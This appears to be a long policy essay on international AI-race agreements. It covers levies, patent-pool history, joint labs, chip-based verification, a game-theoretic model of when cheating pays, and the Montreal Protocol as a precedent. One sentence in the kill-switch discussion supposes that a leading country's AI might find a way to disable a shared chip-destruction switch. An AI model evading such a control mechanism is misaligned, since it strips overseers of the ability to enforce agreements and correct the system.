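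Any levy needs someone with the power to collect it. Oil importers have paid one for decades under international agreements on compensation for tanker spills. A company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year pays by the tonne, regardless of whose ship caused the damage. Member governments report the quantities, and their laws require the companies to pay. An AI levy could copy this arrangement, with each government reporting the large data centres on its territory. But oil passes through ports that already measure it, and the companies that receive it have far less influence over their governments than a frontier AI developer might.

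If the leader's government refused to collect the levy, other countries could charge developers on sales to their own citizens. The United States would then not have to tax American companies for the benefit of foreigners, but it could still retaliate. After India introduced a 2% charge on foreign online companies' Indian revenue in 2020, the United States threatened tariffs, and India dropped the charge in 2024. A large group of countries would be harder to pressure, though each member would be tempted to leave in return for a private trade deal.

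## Pooling inventions among rivals: patent pools and joint AI development

Levies share the winner's earnings after the race ends. Rivals can also share earlier, by letting one another use each new invention as soon as it exists, which makes inventing it first less valuable. Companies have done this through patent pools since the 1850s, and economists have measured what happened to invention afterwards. These pools offer rare direct evidence on whether sharing slows rivals down, although slowing down was seldom the stated aim.

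### How a pool divides the gains

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, usually for 20 years. When several companies own patents on parts of the same product, each can block the others. In a patent pool, they license those patents as a bundle to each other and often to outsiders. A manufacturer then signs one contract and pays one fee instead of bargaining with every owner.

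The members have to split the fee, and the simplest rule is to count patents. If a pool collects $100 million a year on 200 patents, a company with 20 of them gets $10 million, even if nobody could build the product without those 20. Layne-Farrar and Lerner (2011), in *To join or not to join*, found that members seemed more willing to accept this rule when their contributions were of similar value, and that owners of the most valuable patents preferred to stay out of pools that used it. The leader in an AI race would be in the same position as those owners. But companies that both owned patents and sold products were more likely to join, which is encouraging because the frontier AI developers all sell products built on their own technology.

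Many pools also require members to add the patents they obtain later. This can discourage invention, though less so the more the pool pays for new patents. In a hypothetical example, an improvement costs $8 million to develop, and a company that kept it to itself would earn $12 million from it, mostly by taking customers from rivals. If every member can use it free from the first day, the inventor only saves $5 million on its own production, which is $3 million less than it spent. It would do better to wait, since it would save the same $5 million if another member did the work. But if the other members had to pay the inventor $4 million in royalties, it would gain $9 million in all, enough to cover the cost of the research.

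### What happened to invention when rivals pooled

The first American patent pool, the Sewing Machine Combination, ran from 1856 to 1877. In *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?*, Lampe and Moser (2010) studied patenting before, during and after the pool. They also tracked how many stitches a minute the machines could sew, because a company can file patents without improving its product. By both measures, progress slowed once the pool formed and recovered only after it dissolved. The pool lowered licence fees, but its members paid less than outsiders and faced fewer lawsuits. New companies turned to inferior designs that the pool's patents did not cover. This evidence is weak, though, because it comes from a single industry, and especially because the period includes the Civil War.

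The 1930s provide a larger sample, because the US government relaxed its competition rules during the Depression and companies formed pools freely. Lampe and Moser (2013), in *Patent Pools, Competition, and Innovation*, collected 75,396 patent applications from 20 industries between 1921 and 1948. They compared 433 of the patent office's narrow technology classes that contained a pooled patent with 828 closely related classes that did not. Patenting followed similar trends in both groups until the pools formed. Afterwards, each pooled patent in a class was associated with 0.36 fewer applications a year, a fall of 14%. The fall averaged 9% in the first five years and 17% after that. The fall was still 11% when they gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited often, so the missing patents were not all trivial.

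Almost all of the decline came from technologies in which the pool had combined the patents of competing companies. Patenting fell by 56% in those technologies and barely changed where one company had already owned all the patents. Members may have invented less once they had no rivals to beat, but that explains little of the decline, because outsiders filed about 97% of the patents and the result was much the same when Lampe and Moser left out the members' own. Archives suggest that pools frightened outsiders away or shut them out. Two makers of furniture slip covers filed their first lawsuit nine days after pooling their patents, and an American maker of aircraft instruments agreed with its European partners to stay out of each other's markets. An AI pool would have no such power over a Chinese developer, so the 14% figure is a poor guide to how much a pool would slow frontier AI development.

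Colour film is a closer parallel to an agreement between a leader and a follower. In the early 1930s, Technicolor dominated colour film-making with a costly camera that ran three strips of film at once. Both Technicolor and Kodak were working on a cheaper method that needed only one strip. In 1934, they pooled their patents, and Kodak promised not to process the single-strip film commercially. Research then slowed. Kodak spent $15 million on improving colour film between 1921 and 1948, more than $3 million of it in 1948 alone, the year after the government sued. It released a single-strip film good enough for studios in 1950, as the courts were opening up the two companies' patents. The share of American films shot in colour then rose from 20% in 1950 to 58% in 1954. Competition from television probably also sped up the studios' move to colour, but the timing of Kodak's research is hard to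 explain without the pool. Most pools, however, do not include an explicit promise by the follower to hold back, as Kodak's did.

Pools formed since the late 1990s have had different effects. American and European authorities now accept pools that contain only patents a product can't do without, as long as members remain free to license their patents separately. Lerner and Tirole (2003) showed in *Efficient Patent Pools* that if the patents are alternatives to one another, members with this freedom will undercut the pool's price, so the pool can't be used to suppress competition. The freedom has no effect on a pool when manufacturers need all of its patents together.

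In *The Effect of Patent Pools on Patenting and Innovation*, Baron and Pohlmann (2015) studied 50 attempts to launch such pools for technologies like DVDs and mobile phones. Companies filed more patents after the early pools were announced, and future members accounted for most of the increase. However, the number of patents weighted by citations did not change significantly. Many of these pools pay members by the number of patents they contribute, so companies probably filed some of the extra patents to claim a bigger share.

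Companies may also speed up their research before a pool forms. *Patent pools and dynamic R&D incentives* models companies that expect to form a pool, and finds that they invest more and work faster until they have the essential patents. Lampe and Moser found a similar rush, with patenting about 9% higher in the year before a pool formed. If governments announced an AI pool two years ahead and based each developer's share on what it contributed, they could speed up the race. Basing shares on what each developer had at a date before the announcement would remove that incentive.

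### The pool the US government wanted

In January 1917, with the United States about to enter the First World War, the secretaries of war and the navy asked aircraft makers to settle their patent disputes. The company that held the Wright brothers' patent was demanding $1,000 per aeroplane, and some manufacturers hesitated to accept government contracts for fear of a lawsuit. The company gave way after Congress passed legislation that would have let the government take over the patents, as Bittlingmayer (1988) recounts in *Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement*, and the prospect of large military orders also helped.

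Members of the new pool paid $200 per aeroplane. Of that, the Wright company got $135, its rival Curtiss got $40, and the association that ran the pool kept $25. Members could use each other's later patents without paying more, unless arbitrators judged an invention to be a major advance. Up to 1933, the pool paid out $4.36 million in royalties. Wright and Curtiss received $2 million each, and all the other inventors shared $360,000.

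Bittlingmayer argues that aviation kept advancing despite the small reward for new patents, because companies could still win customers by combining the shared patents into a better aeroplane. Douglas's share of the passenger aircraft flown by US airlines rose from zero in 1932 to 93% in 1944, then fell to 27% in 1965. Cruising speeds rose from under 200 to over 500 miles an hour between the 1930s and the 1960s. AI developers that shared every technique would likewise still compete to sell the best model, and governments would still want the most capable military systems.

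Other historians think the pool did harm. Katznelson and Howells argue in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up* (2015) that patents were not blocking manufacturers before 1917, and that officials invented the problem to get cheap licences. After the pool formed, patenting declined and aircraft sales hardly grew for a decade, but the end of the war and a glut of surplus aircraft could explain much of that.

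The government had promoted the pool, but in March 1972 the Department of Justice sued the association and 20 companies, alleging that the pool had "hindered and delayed" research on aircraft inventions (Department of Justice, 1972). A settlement ended the pool in 1975.

### Two health pools

The Medicines Patent Pool, which the health agency Unitaid founded in 2010, shares inventions between rich and poor countries rather than among rivals. It persuades drug companies to license their patents, then passes the rights to manufacturers that sell cheap generic versions in poorer countries. By June 2026, it had signed agreements with 23 patent holders, covering 13 HIV drugs and other products (Medicines Patent Pool, 2026).

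WHO and Costa Rica started the COVID-19 Technology Access Pool in May 2020 and asked companies to share patents, data and manufacturing knowledge for vaccines, drugs and tests. Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, called the idea "nonsense" and "dangerous". The pool got its first licence only in November 2021, for an antibody test from a Spanish public research council. The US National Institutes of Health added several technologies in 2022, and a Taiwanese company, Medigen, offered its vaccine in 2023. None of the leading vaccine makers joined, and WHO replaced the pool with a broader programme in 2024.

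Yet in November 2021 Pfizer licensed its COVID-19 pill through the Medicines Patent Pool for 95 countries. The difference was how much the company stood to lose. If a drug earns 1,000 a year in rich countries and 10 in poor ones, a licence limited to the poor countries puts only 10 at risk, while a worldwide licence risks all 1,010. In 2021, Pfizer sold about $37 billion of its COVID-19 vaccine, much of it to wealthy governments that competitors could also have supplied under a worldwide pool. HIV drug companies had also faced years of public anger over prices, and several governments had overridden their patents, so they gave up less by licensing voluntarily than one would estimate from sales alone. A pill is also much easier to copy from its patent than a vaccine.

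The Medicines Patent Pool has helped patients, though by less than its list of licences implies. *Licensing life-saving drugs for developing countries* reports an immediate and large rise in licensing when a patent entered the pool, but much smaller rises in the number of suppliers and in sales. One licence covers many countries, and a manufacturer may launch in only some of them. According to UMass Amherst, the economist Lucy Xiaolu Wang found that adding a drug to the pool raised the generic share of purchases in a country by about seven percentage points. She also found a slight increase in follow-up clinical research. Sharing with poor countries therefore did not weaken drug companies' motive to innovate, since they kept their profitable markets. An AI developer that licensed older models to low-income countries would also keep its profitable markets, and with them its motive to race.

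Patent owners can also stay out of the pool and set their own licence terms. Medical Brief's *Gilead inks deal for generic HIV drug supply to low-income nations* reports that Gilead licensed its HIV prevention drug lenacapavir directly to six generic manufacturers, covering 120 countries. In July 2026, Merck announced seven such licences for a monthly prevention pill that was still in trials. The campaign group Make Medicines Affordable objects in *Alimatravir Should Cost $3 a Year* (2026) that Merck left out countries with high rates of new infection. But ViiV left out many of the same countries when it licensed a similar drug through the pool, so joining would not necessarily have led Merck to cover more countries.

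A holdout does more damage when members need its technology. In an example from Bittlingmayer, three companies own one patent each, and each patent is worth 1 to every company that can use it. Sharing all three is worth 9 in total, or 3 per company. Two companies that pool without the third get only 4 together, so the third can demand up to 5 for joining. If none of the patents works without the others, the third company can demand nearly all of the value. A leading AI developer could bargain in the same way, and it could also keep racing alone while the members waited.

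### Proposals to pool AI development

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in its 2018 charter. It promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building human-level general AI before OpenAI did. The charter left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years. If every developer made and kept this promise, they would all be working on a single project during the last and most dangerous stage of the race.

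The promise has never been tested, at least in public. OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is safety-conscious and close enough, and no rival could sue over its decision. In November 2023, after dismissing Sam Altman, OpenAI's board approached Anthropic about a merger, according to news reports, but no merger followed and Altman returned within days. In 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business to make it easier to raise money from investors, who expect a return from winning. At the end of 2026, it was still competing with all the other leading developers. A usable version of the promise would name an outside judge, set the criteria in advance and bind the other developers too.

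Ho, Trager and colleagues proposed a Frontier AI Collaborative in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). This partnership of governments and companies would build advanced models, or buy access to them, and distribute them to countries that would otherwise go without. They compared it to the vaccine alliance Gavi and worried that it could spread dangerous capabilities along with useful ones. The plan was meant to widen access rather than slow the race, and no government has set it up. In 2025 the UN did create a panel similar to another of the paper's proposals, an international scientific body to assess AI.

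The Multinational AGI Consortium, which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023, would slow the race directly by making one secure laboratory the only place in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Member states would run the laboratory and share the benefits. Everyone else would have to keep their training compute below a limit. No state has adopted the plan. Miotti's campaign group, ControlAI, proposed a joint laboratory again in *A Narrow Path* (2024), but in that plan it would come after a long ban on superintelligence.

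A joint laboratory removes the competition among its members, much as publishing all findings does in Gan's model. But it could also develop AI faster than any of them could alone. Three developers with 100, 80 and 60 units of compute would together have 240, along with the best methods of all three. The founders would therefore need to agree to limit the pace of development as well as to merge. They would also have to either leave China out, in which case it would keep racing, or include it and give up the American lead.

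### Why AI knowledge is harder to pool than patents

Patents do little to hold back AI developers. Google obtained a patent in 2019 on the transformer, the design behind most current language models, yet its rivals built their models on the same design without needing a patent pool. AI developers' advantages lie in unpublished training methods, model weights and the experience of their staff.

Secret methods are harder to pool than patents. Anyone can look up a company's patents, and the owner can still sue a user who breaks the contract. Secrets have no public register, so the other members couldn't check whether a developer that handed over 40 training methods had held back its best one. Secrets are also hard to price, because a buyer can't judge a method without learning it, and then no longer needs to pay. The aircraft pool could handle departures by keeping the leaver's existing patents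 available to everyone else, but no contract can remove what a departing member's engineers have learned about rivals' methods.

Permission to use an invention is also worth little without the skill to use it. In October 2020, Moderna promised not to enforce its COVID-19 vaccine patents during the pandemic, but it did not teach other companies how to make the vaccine, so Afrigen, a South African company, had to work out much of the process itself. Sustained teaching can provide the missing skill. According to the Medicines Patent Pool's *From innovation to access*, 13 manufacturers in poorer countries received training in the technology between 2023 and 2025.

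A company can run another developer's model weights without understanding how the model was trained. Members of a pool could keep their weights in a jointly guarded data centre and send queries to the models there, which would prevent copying but leave the training methods unshared. Some knowledge of those methods already spreads without any agreement, when staff change employers. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, so these companies learn some of each other's secrets by hiring each other's researchers, but they are still racing.

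### What competition law allows

In the aircraft case, the government objected to delay, which would be the purpose of an agreement to slow AI. American law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually judge joint research by weighing its benefits against its harms, and a federal statute limits the damages that registered research ventures can owe. Developers that shared safety tests or ran a joint safety laboratory would probably be acting legally. A private promise by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to hold back better models would look much more like a cartel.

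Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public by encouraging shoddy work. In 1969, the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a royalty-free patent pool to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled. The European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in 2021 for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases beyond what the law required. In the two car cases, slower progress made the public less safe. AI developers could argue that slower progress would make the public safer, but they would be asking a court to accept that argument after they had signed the agreement.

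Governments can remove most of the antitrust risk beforehand. Under the Defense Production Act, the US president can approve voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, which gives participants a legal defence against antitrust suits. Congress could also exempt agreements on specific limits to AI development from antitrust law. Better still, a law could impose the limits on each developer separately, so that the companies would not need an agreement. However, an American exemption would not bind the European Commission, and every leading American developer sells in Europe.

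## Checking compliance and making the leader's promise credible

When a follower agrees to slow down in return for a share of the gains, the leader needs to know that the follower isn't secretly training a stronger model. The follower, in turn, needs to know that the leader will still share after it has won, when it may no longer need anyone's cooperation.

### What inspectors would count

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) describes Plan A, the most detailed proposal for a slowdown that both sides can check. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Other countries follow the same rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. The authors recommend the plan but give something like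 it only a 5% to 20% chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo.

Inspectors would mainly count chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, describes three steps:

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips. Only a few factories make them, and auditors from both sides check that they ship only to licensed customers.
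2. They trace existing chips through the manufacturers' sales records and look for data centres large enough to use a power plant's entire output.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres that the other side can inspect.

The planners expect to find about 98.5% of existing chips this way. In its *Summary* (2026), MIRI, a research institute that favours halting the development of superintelligence, also recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, because many data centres don't train AI and the chip supply chain is easier to secure. Some of this work could start immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed.

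Inspectors need to do more than count chips, because most chips that run AI models can also train them. One way to separate the two uses is to limit how fast the machines exchange data. A running model mostly sends and receives text, while training requires machines to exchange very large updates. If inspectors capped each rack of chips at 10 megabytes a second, sending one full update of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take more than a day. Some training methods need fewer updates, so inspectors would also have to rerun a random sample of the data centre's work and check that the results match.

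An agreement also has to define which training runs are forbidden. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The limit is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. Because better training methods would make a fixed limit less effective, the draft lets the parties change the limit and restricts research into such methods. Inspectors would use interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance with the research rules.

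### Why the time to respond runs out

Even good inspections may not find a secret programme until it has been running for months. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how much time a country has to respond and whether both sides would pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating.

In the main example, the follower is six months behind when both countries pause. If it secretly resumed work, it would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower gets 81% of its initial speed from ideas that spread from the leader, and fewer of these are left to copy as it gets closer.

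Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives the same rate for the compute used to train frontier models over the past decade, though the world's stock of chips may grow at a different rate. A follower that starts cheating later has more compute, so it catches up sooner. If it started after two years of pause, it would need only 5.74 months to catch up, even though the visible gap between the two countries hadn't changed.

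Gan gives each outcome a value, which is the same for both countries. Cooperation is worth 2.5 and an open race 1.0. A secret advance that the rival doesn't answer in time is worth 3.2 to the cheat. A country that waits while its rival advances gets only 0.6, so if it discovers the cheating in time it restarts its own programme, and both end up with the 1.0 from racing. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if the chance of getting caught in time is at least

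(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) = 32%.

Inspectors have to achieve that 32% within the follower's catch-up time, so monitoring has to become more intensive and expensive as that time shrinks. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Can the deal hold? |
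|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months. Plan A's pause is meant to last 60 months.

Negotiators could make the deal last longer. If monitoring cost half as much, the deal would hold until month 31.8, close to the end of the 36-month pause in Gan's example. If the follower had to do as much safety research as the leader, the deal would hold until month 25.5, because cooperation would be safer and each side would have more to lose by cheating. The leader could help by sharing its safety research, which doesn't shorten the follower's catch-up time in this model. Slow decisions would shorten the deal. If a government needed two months to restart its programme after discovering a breach, the deal would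 hold only until month 10.9, so governments should decide in advance how to respond.

The form in which the leader shares its gains also affects how long the deal lasts. If the leader shares them as chips for training, it has less time to respond. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at the original cost the deal could not start. Plan A faces this problem because it deliberately lets other companies and countries catch up.

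These dates illustrate how an agreement could fail and are not predictions. Gan chose the values of the outcomes and the cost of monitoring without evidence. The example's pause also comes earlier in AI development than Plan A's. The example assumes that a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a country could use it for a cyberattack. In the same model, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the paused leader, but after the leader restarted on schedule, its AI would still be the first to surpass human scientists.

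Deterring cheating is also easier than preventing it. A 32% chance of getting caught is enough to deter a follower, but one that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which at the start of the pause would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the deal.

The leader's threat to restart must also be believable. When Gan uses the wider scenario's much higher risks, including an 80% chance of catastrophe from a race, the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than join the race. Six months of safety research make the threat believable, and the deal can then hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

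### Paying the reluctant side to stay

An agreement only works if both countries join, so the country that gains less limits how much monitoring it can include. In an invented example, enough monitoring costs each country 10 units. Before that cost, the deal is worth 18 to the leader and 8 to the follower. The follower would lose 2 by joining, so it refuses, even though the two countries together would gain 6. If the leader pays the follower 5, each country gains 3.

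The timing of the payment matters too. In one of Gan's variations, the leader expects 55% of the control that the two countries would compete for in a race. The follower gains less from cooperation, and the deal holds only until month 10.8. Gan doesn't include payments, but the formulas can accommodate them. If the leader pays the follower 0.2, about an eighth of the leader's gain, but only at the end of the deal and only if the follower has complied, the deal can hold until about month 18.9. It lasts longer because the follower gains more by joining and loses more by cheating. If the follower could keep the money after cheating, no payment would extend the deal much beyond month 12.

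### When inspections threaten security

In Gan's model, the only cost of monitoring is the resources it uses. In practice, this cost may be fairly low. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate that the initial hardware for Plan A would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre. But the planners' estimate is for equipment that is one to two years from being ready.

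The loss of secrecy may be a bigger problem. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), which Gan cites, that the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. An American inspector who counts chips in a Chinese data centre also learns where it is, how it gets its power and perhaps how to break into its network. China's military would have reason to fear that the United States might use this information in an attack. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to spy on Saddam Hussein's government.

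At the start of the pause in Gan's example, each country has 0.64 to spare after paying for monitoring, so it would still join if inspections harmed its security by less than that. By month 18 it has only 0.04 to spare, and even a small loss of security would end the deal. Inspections therefore need to become less intrusive as well as cheaper. Instruments could report only whether a data centre had broken a rule, without revealing what its models were doing, but each side would have to trust that the other hadn't tampered with the instruments.

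Plan A has developers publish their frontier research, which leaves inspectors with fewer secrets to steal but also gives the leader's methods to its rivals. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty, too, would give up the American lead, and that verification could leak sensitive information.

Publication could also help a hidden programme. The planners estimate that the missing 1.5% of chips would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. A defence of the plan in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* adds that a covert project would have about a thirtieth of the compute the leading labs had before the deal. But matching a paused leader takes much less compute than building superintelligence. In Gan's example, the follower's own research only matches what 1.7% of the leader's compute could do, but the follower still catches up in a year because it can copy so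 much.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects to calling Plan A "trustless", meaning that it would work even if each side expected the other to cheat. The parties would still have to trust the initial declarations of compute, the monitoring equipment and the people who interpret the results. Friedman also points out that monitoring can reveal a breach but can't give a government a reason to stay in the agreement. A leader that has pulled far ahead may have very little reason to stay.

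### Why a winner could stop sharing

A follower can easily tell when a payment hasn't arrived, but it may be unable to make the leader pay. Suppose sharing costs the leader 30 a year. While the two countries are close, breaking the promise would cost it 50, because the follower would resume racing and other countries would restrict trade, so the leader keeps paying. If it then develops AI that can defend it against any attack and run its economy without foreign customers, breaking the promise would cost it only 5, and it would stop paying.

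*Sharing the AI Windfall* warns that very advanced AI could let a leading country break nearly all its commitments with few consequences. If other countries merely believe the leader could gain this power, that is enough for the agreement to fail. A follower that expects payments to stop after the breakthrough will count only those it receives before then, and may decide it is better off racing.

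Role-playing games suggest how difficult the problem is. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 rounds of Intelligence Rising, in which players represent governments and AI companies, mainly American and Chinese. Players agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly in only a few rounds. When they did, the facilitator could privately ask each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity chose to cheat. In quite a few rounds, the losing side attacked to stop the winner from deploying its AI.

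The facilitators say "a central challenge" is making sure that parties honour agreements to share benefits and respect each other's sovereignty. They imagine China promising to let Western countries build their own advanced AI, then winning the race and changing its mind. They think preventing this would require developers to build safeguards into the AI itself while the rival watched, which would take unprecedented cooperation on sensitive technology.

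The games are weak evidence of what governments would do. Most players were American or European, and the findings rest on the memories of three facilitators, who had written records of only 17 of the 43 rounds. Players also faced no real-world consequences for cheating. But the games show that people who understand the danger can still be tempted to break an agreement near the end of a race.

### Testing the remedies

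A remedy works against a leader with decisive power only if the leader would still lose more than 30 by breaking its promise, or if the follower has already received most of what it was owed.

**Reputation.** A government that keeps small promises is easier to believe when it makes larger ones, so the United States could start building a record of sharing benefits now. But a good reputation matters mainly to a country that expects to need partners again. A leader that no longer needed partners might still keep its word out of principle or concern for public opinion, but a rival would be unwise to rely on this.

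A ratified treaty is harder to abandon than a president's personal commitment, but no foreign court could force a dominant leader to obey it. Arms agreements often end early even when neither side has decisive power. In 2023, Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and the treaty expired in 2026. In the games, other players often lost trust in existing agreements when the US presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican.

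Domestic law may be more useful, because its force doesn't depend on the follower's strength. If Congress required American AI companies to pay into an international fund, American courts could enforce the payments, and a president who wanted to end them would need Congress to change the law. This protection works only while the courts and Congress can restrain the government. Kokotajlo warns that whoever controls superintelligence could use it in domestic politics too, and that the United States might no longer be a democracy.

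**Phased and reversible steps.** *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that China could halt its frontier programme without dismantling it, so it could restart if the United States broke the deal. The threat of restarting works while the two countries are close in AI capability, but it would be too late to restart after a decisive US breakthrough.

A payment schedule can protect the follower more if most of the money arrives early, but this gives the leader less protection against cheating. If the leader owes 100 over ten years in equal instalments and wins after four, the follower has received 40. If the leader instead pays 20 a year for the first four years, the follower has received 80. But if the follower then cheats in the fifth year, it loses only the remaining 20.

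**Escrow.** The leader could deposit money with a third party, which would release it to the follower if the leader broke its promise. The deposit would have to be beyond the leader's reach, but a dominant leader might be able to pressure any bank or government that held it. The deposit would also deter less as the leader grew richer. Plan A describes an economy that roughly doubles every year. At that rate, a deposit worth 10% of the leader's annual output would be worth only about 0.3% of that output five years later, so losing it would matter little to the leader by then.

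The follower would still receive the deposit, so escrow is more useful as compensation than as a deterrent. A deposit of shares in the leading AI companies would better keep pace with the leader's growth, as long as the custodian held them somewhere the leader's government couldn't cancel them.

The threat of losing money does little to deter a leader that has plenty of it, but the leader will still need computers to run its AI. Plan A would put each country's new data centres abroad, within its rival's reach, such as Chinese ones in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. If 60% of the leader's compute was in such places, the leader could lose 60% of its capacity to run AI by breaking its promise.

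This remedy would work better than the others after a decisive breakthrough, but it could still fail. The leader might need only the 40% at home, or its new weapons might protect the sites abroad. Friedman doubts that making each side vulnerable would produce stability. In a crisis, a government that expected to lose its foreign data centres might attack its rival's first.

**Shared control of compute.** Each country could also hold a switch that destroys the other's newer chips, wherever they are. Under Plan A, if the deal broke down, all compute built since the deal began would be destroyed, partly through such switches, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. This is meant to return both sides to roughly where they started. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* explains that this would be necessary because total compute would grow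 about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, so a race that resumed then would be much faster and more dangerous.

If compute had grown 100-fold, 99% of it would be new. Losing that much would be a severe penalty even for a dominant country. But its AI might find a way to disable the switch, and a follower might hesitate to use it. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2037, and most people depend on the income that AI produces. Destroying the other side's chips would ruin its economy and invite retaliation in kind, so a threat to do it over a late payment would hardly be believable.

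In a milder version, the chips would slow down unless both governments renewed a permit each month. The follower could then respond to a missed payment by withholding part of the next permit, but it could also invent a breach and demand more money. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises Plan A for explaining how the parties would watch and destroy each other's compute but not how they would make decisions. As with hosted access, an outsider would have to rule on breaches, and the agreement would need to limit how much compute either side could withhold in the meantime.

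### Keeping the leader from pulling away

Because none of these remedies is reliable after one side has won, the follower's best protection is to stop the leader from gaining decisive power while the agreement is in force. Inspecting the leader is therefore as important as inspecting the follower. In Gan's main example, the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that time also shrinks as compute grows, and 12 months of full-speed progress would give the leader a decisive advantage, the deal holds only until month 12.4 instead of month 18.9.

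Plan A addresses this by setting a common ceiling on capabilities, which both countries raise at the same time and rate. Neither can then win without breaking a rule that the other is checking, and each can still punish the other for failing to share. The United States would have to give up the chance of a decisive victory, which is a much larger concession than a share of its AI companies' profits.

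## Dealing with states that stay out, free-ride or break the terms

A state outside an AI agreement can still enjoy much of what the agreement produces. If members slow down and make a catastrophe less likely, outsiders are safer too, even though they have accepted no limits. Such a state is a free rider. If too many states free-ride, the agreement won't have enough members to slow the race.

### The arithmetic of joining

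A state gains from joining if

benefits reserved for members + penalties for staying out > cost of restraint.

The left side includes only the benefits the state would miss by staying out. Lower risk counts only to the extent that the state's own membership reduces it. A country with no AI programme hardly reduces the risk by joining. The cost of restraint includes lost profits, lost security and the burden of inspections.

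In an invented example, a state would lose 60 through restraint and receive benefits worth 80 under the agreement. If outsiders get none of these benefits, the state gains 20 by joining. If outsiders get half of them, the state receives 40 without joining. Joining would then add only another 40, less than the 60 lost through restraint, so the state would be 20 worse off as a member.

| | Offer | Part reserved for members | Penalty for staying out | Gain from joining |
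|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leakage | 80 | 80 | 0 | +20 |
| Half leaks | 80 | 40 | 0 | −20 |
| Half leaks, larger offer | 120 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Half leaks, penalty added | 80 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Half leaks, some of each | 100 | 50 | 10 | 0 |

In the last three rows, the state only breaks even by joining. To restore its original gain of 20, members would have to double the offer to 160 or impose a penalty of 40. When half the benefits leak, each unit added to the offer raises the state's gain from joining by only half a unit, so a penalty has twice the effect of an equal increase in the offer. But the effect of a penalty depends on how likely the state thinks members are to impose it. If it sees an even chance that they will back down, a threatened penalty of 40 is worth only 20.

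Members can also try to keep the benefits from reaching outsiders. They can withhold chips and hosted access, but not published research or open model weights. Even hosted access lets users copy a model's capabilities through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese developers' growing use of distillation could undercut American chip controls.

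### How the ozone treaty got everyone to join

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, faced the same problem. The best known of these chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, in aerosols and to clean electronics. A country that stayed out could have kept making CFCs and sold them to countries that had closed their own factories. Yet every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

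The Montreal Protocol's trade limits gave countries a reason to join, because those that stayed out lost suppliers and customers among its members. From 1990, members banned imports of CFCs from non-members. They later banned CFC exports to non-members, and imports from them of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners.

China and India had large home markets, so they had less to lose from the trade limits. They also objected to paying for damage that richer countries had mostly caused. In 1990, members agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million available if China and India joined, which both soon did. The budget for 2024 to 2026 is $965 million, and donors have contributed well over $4 billion since the fund began.

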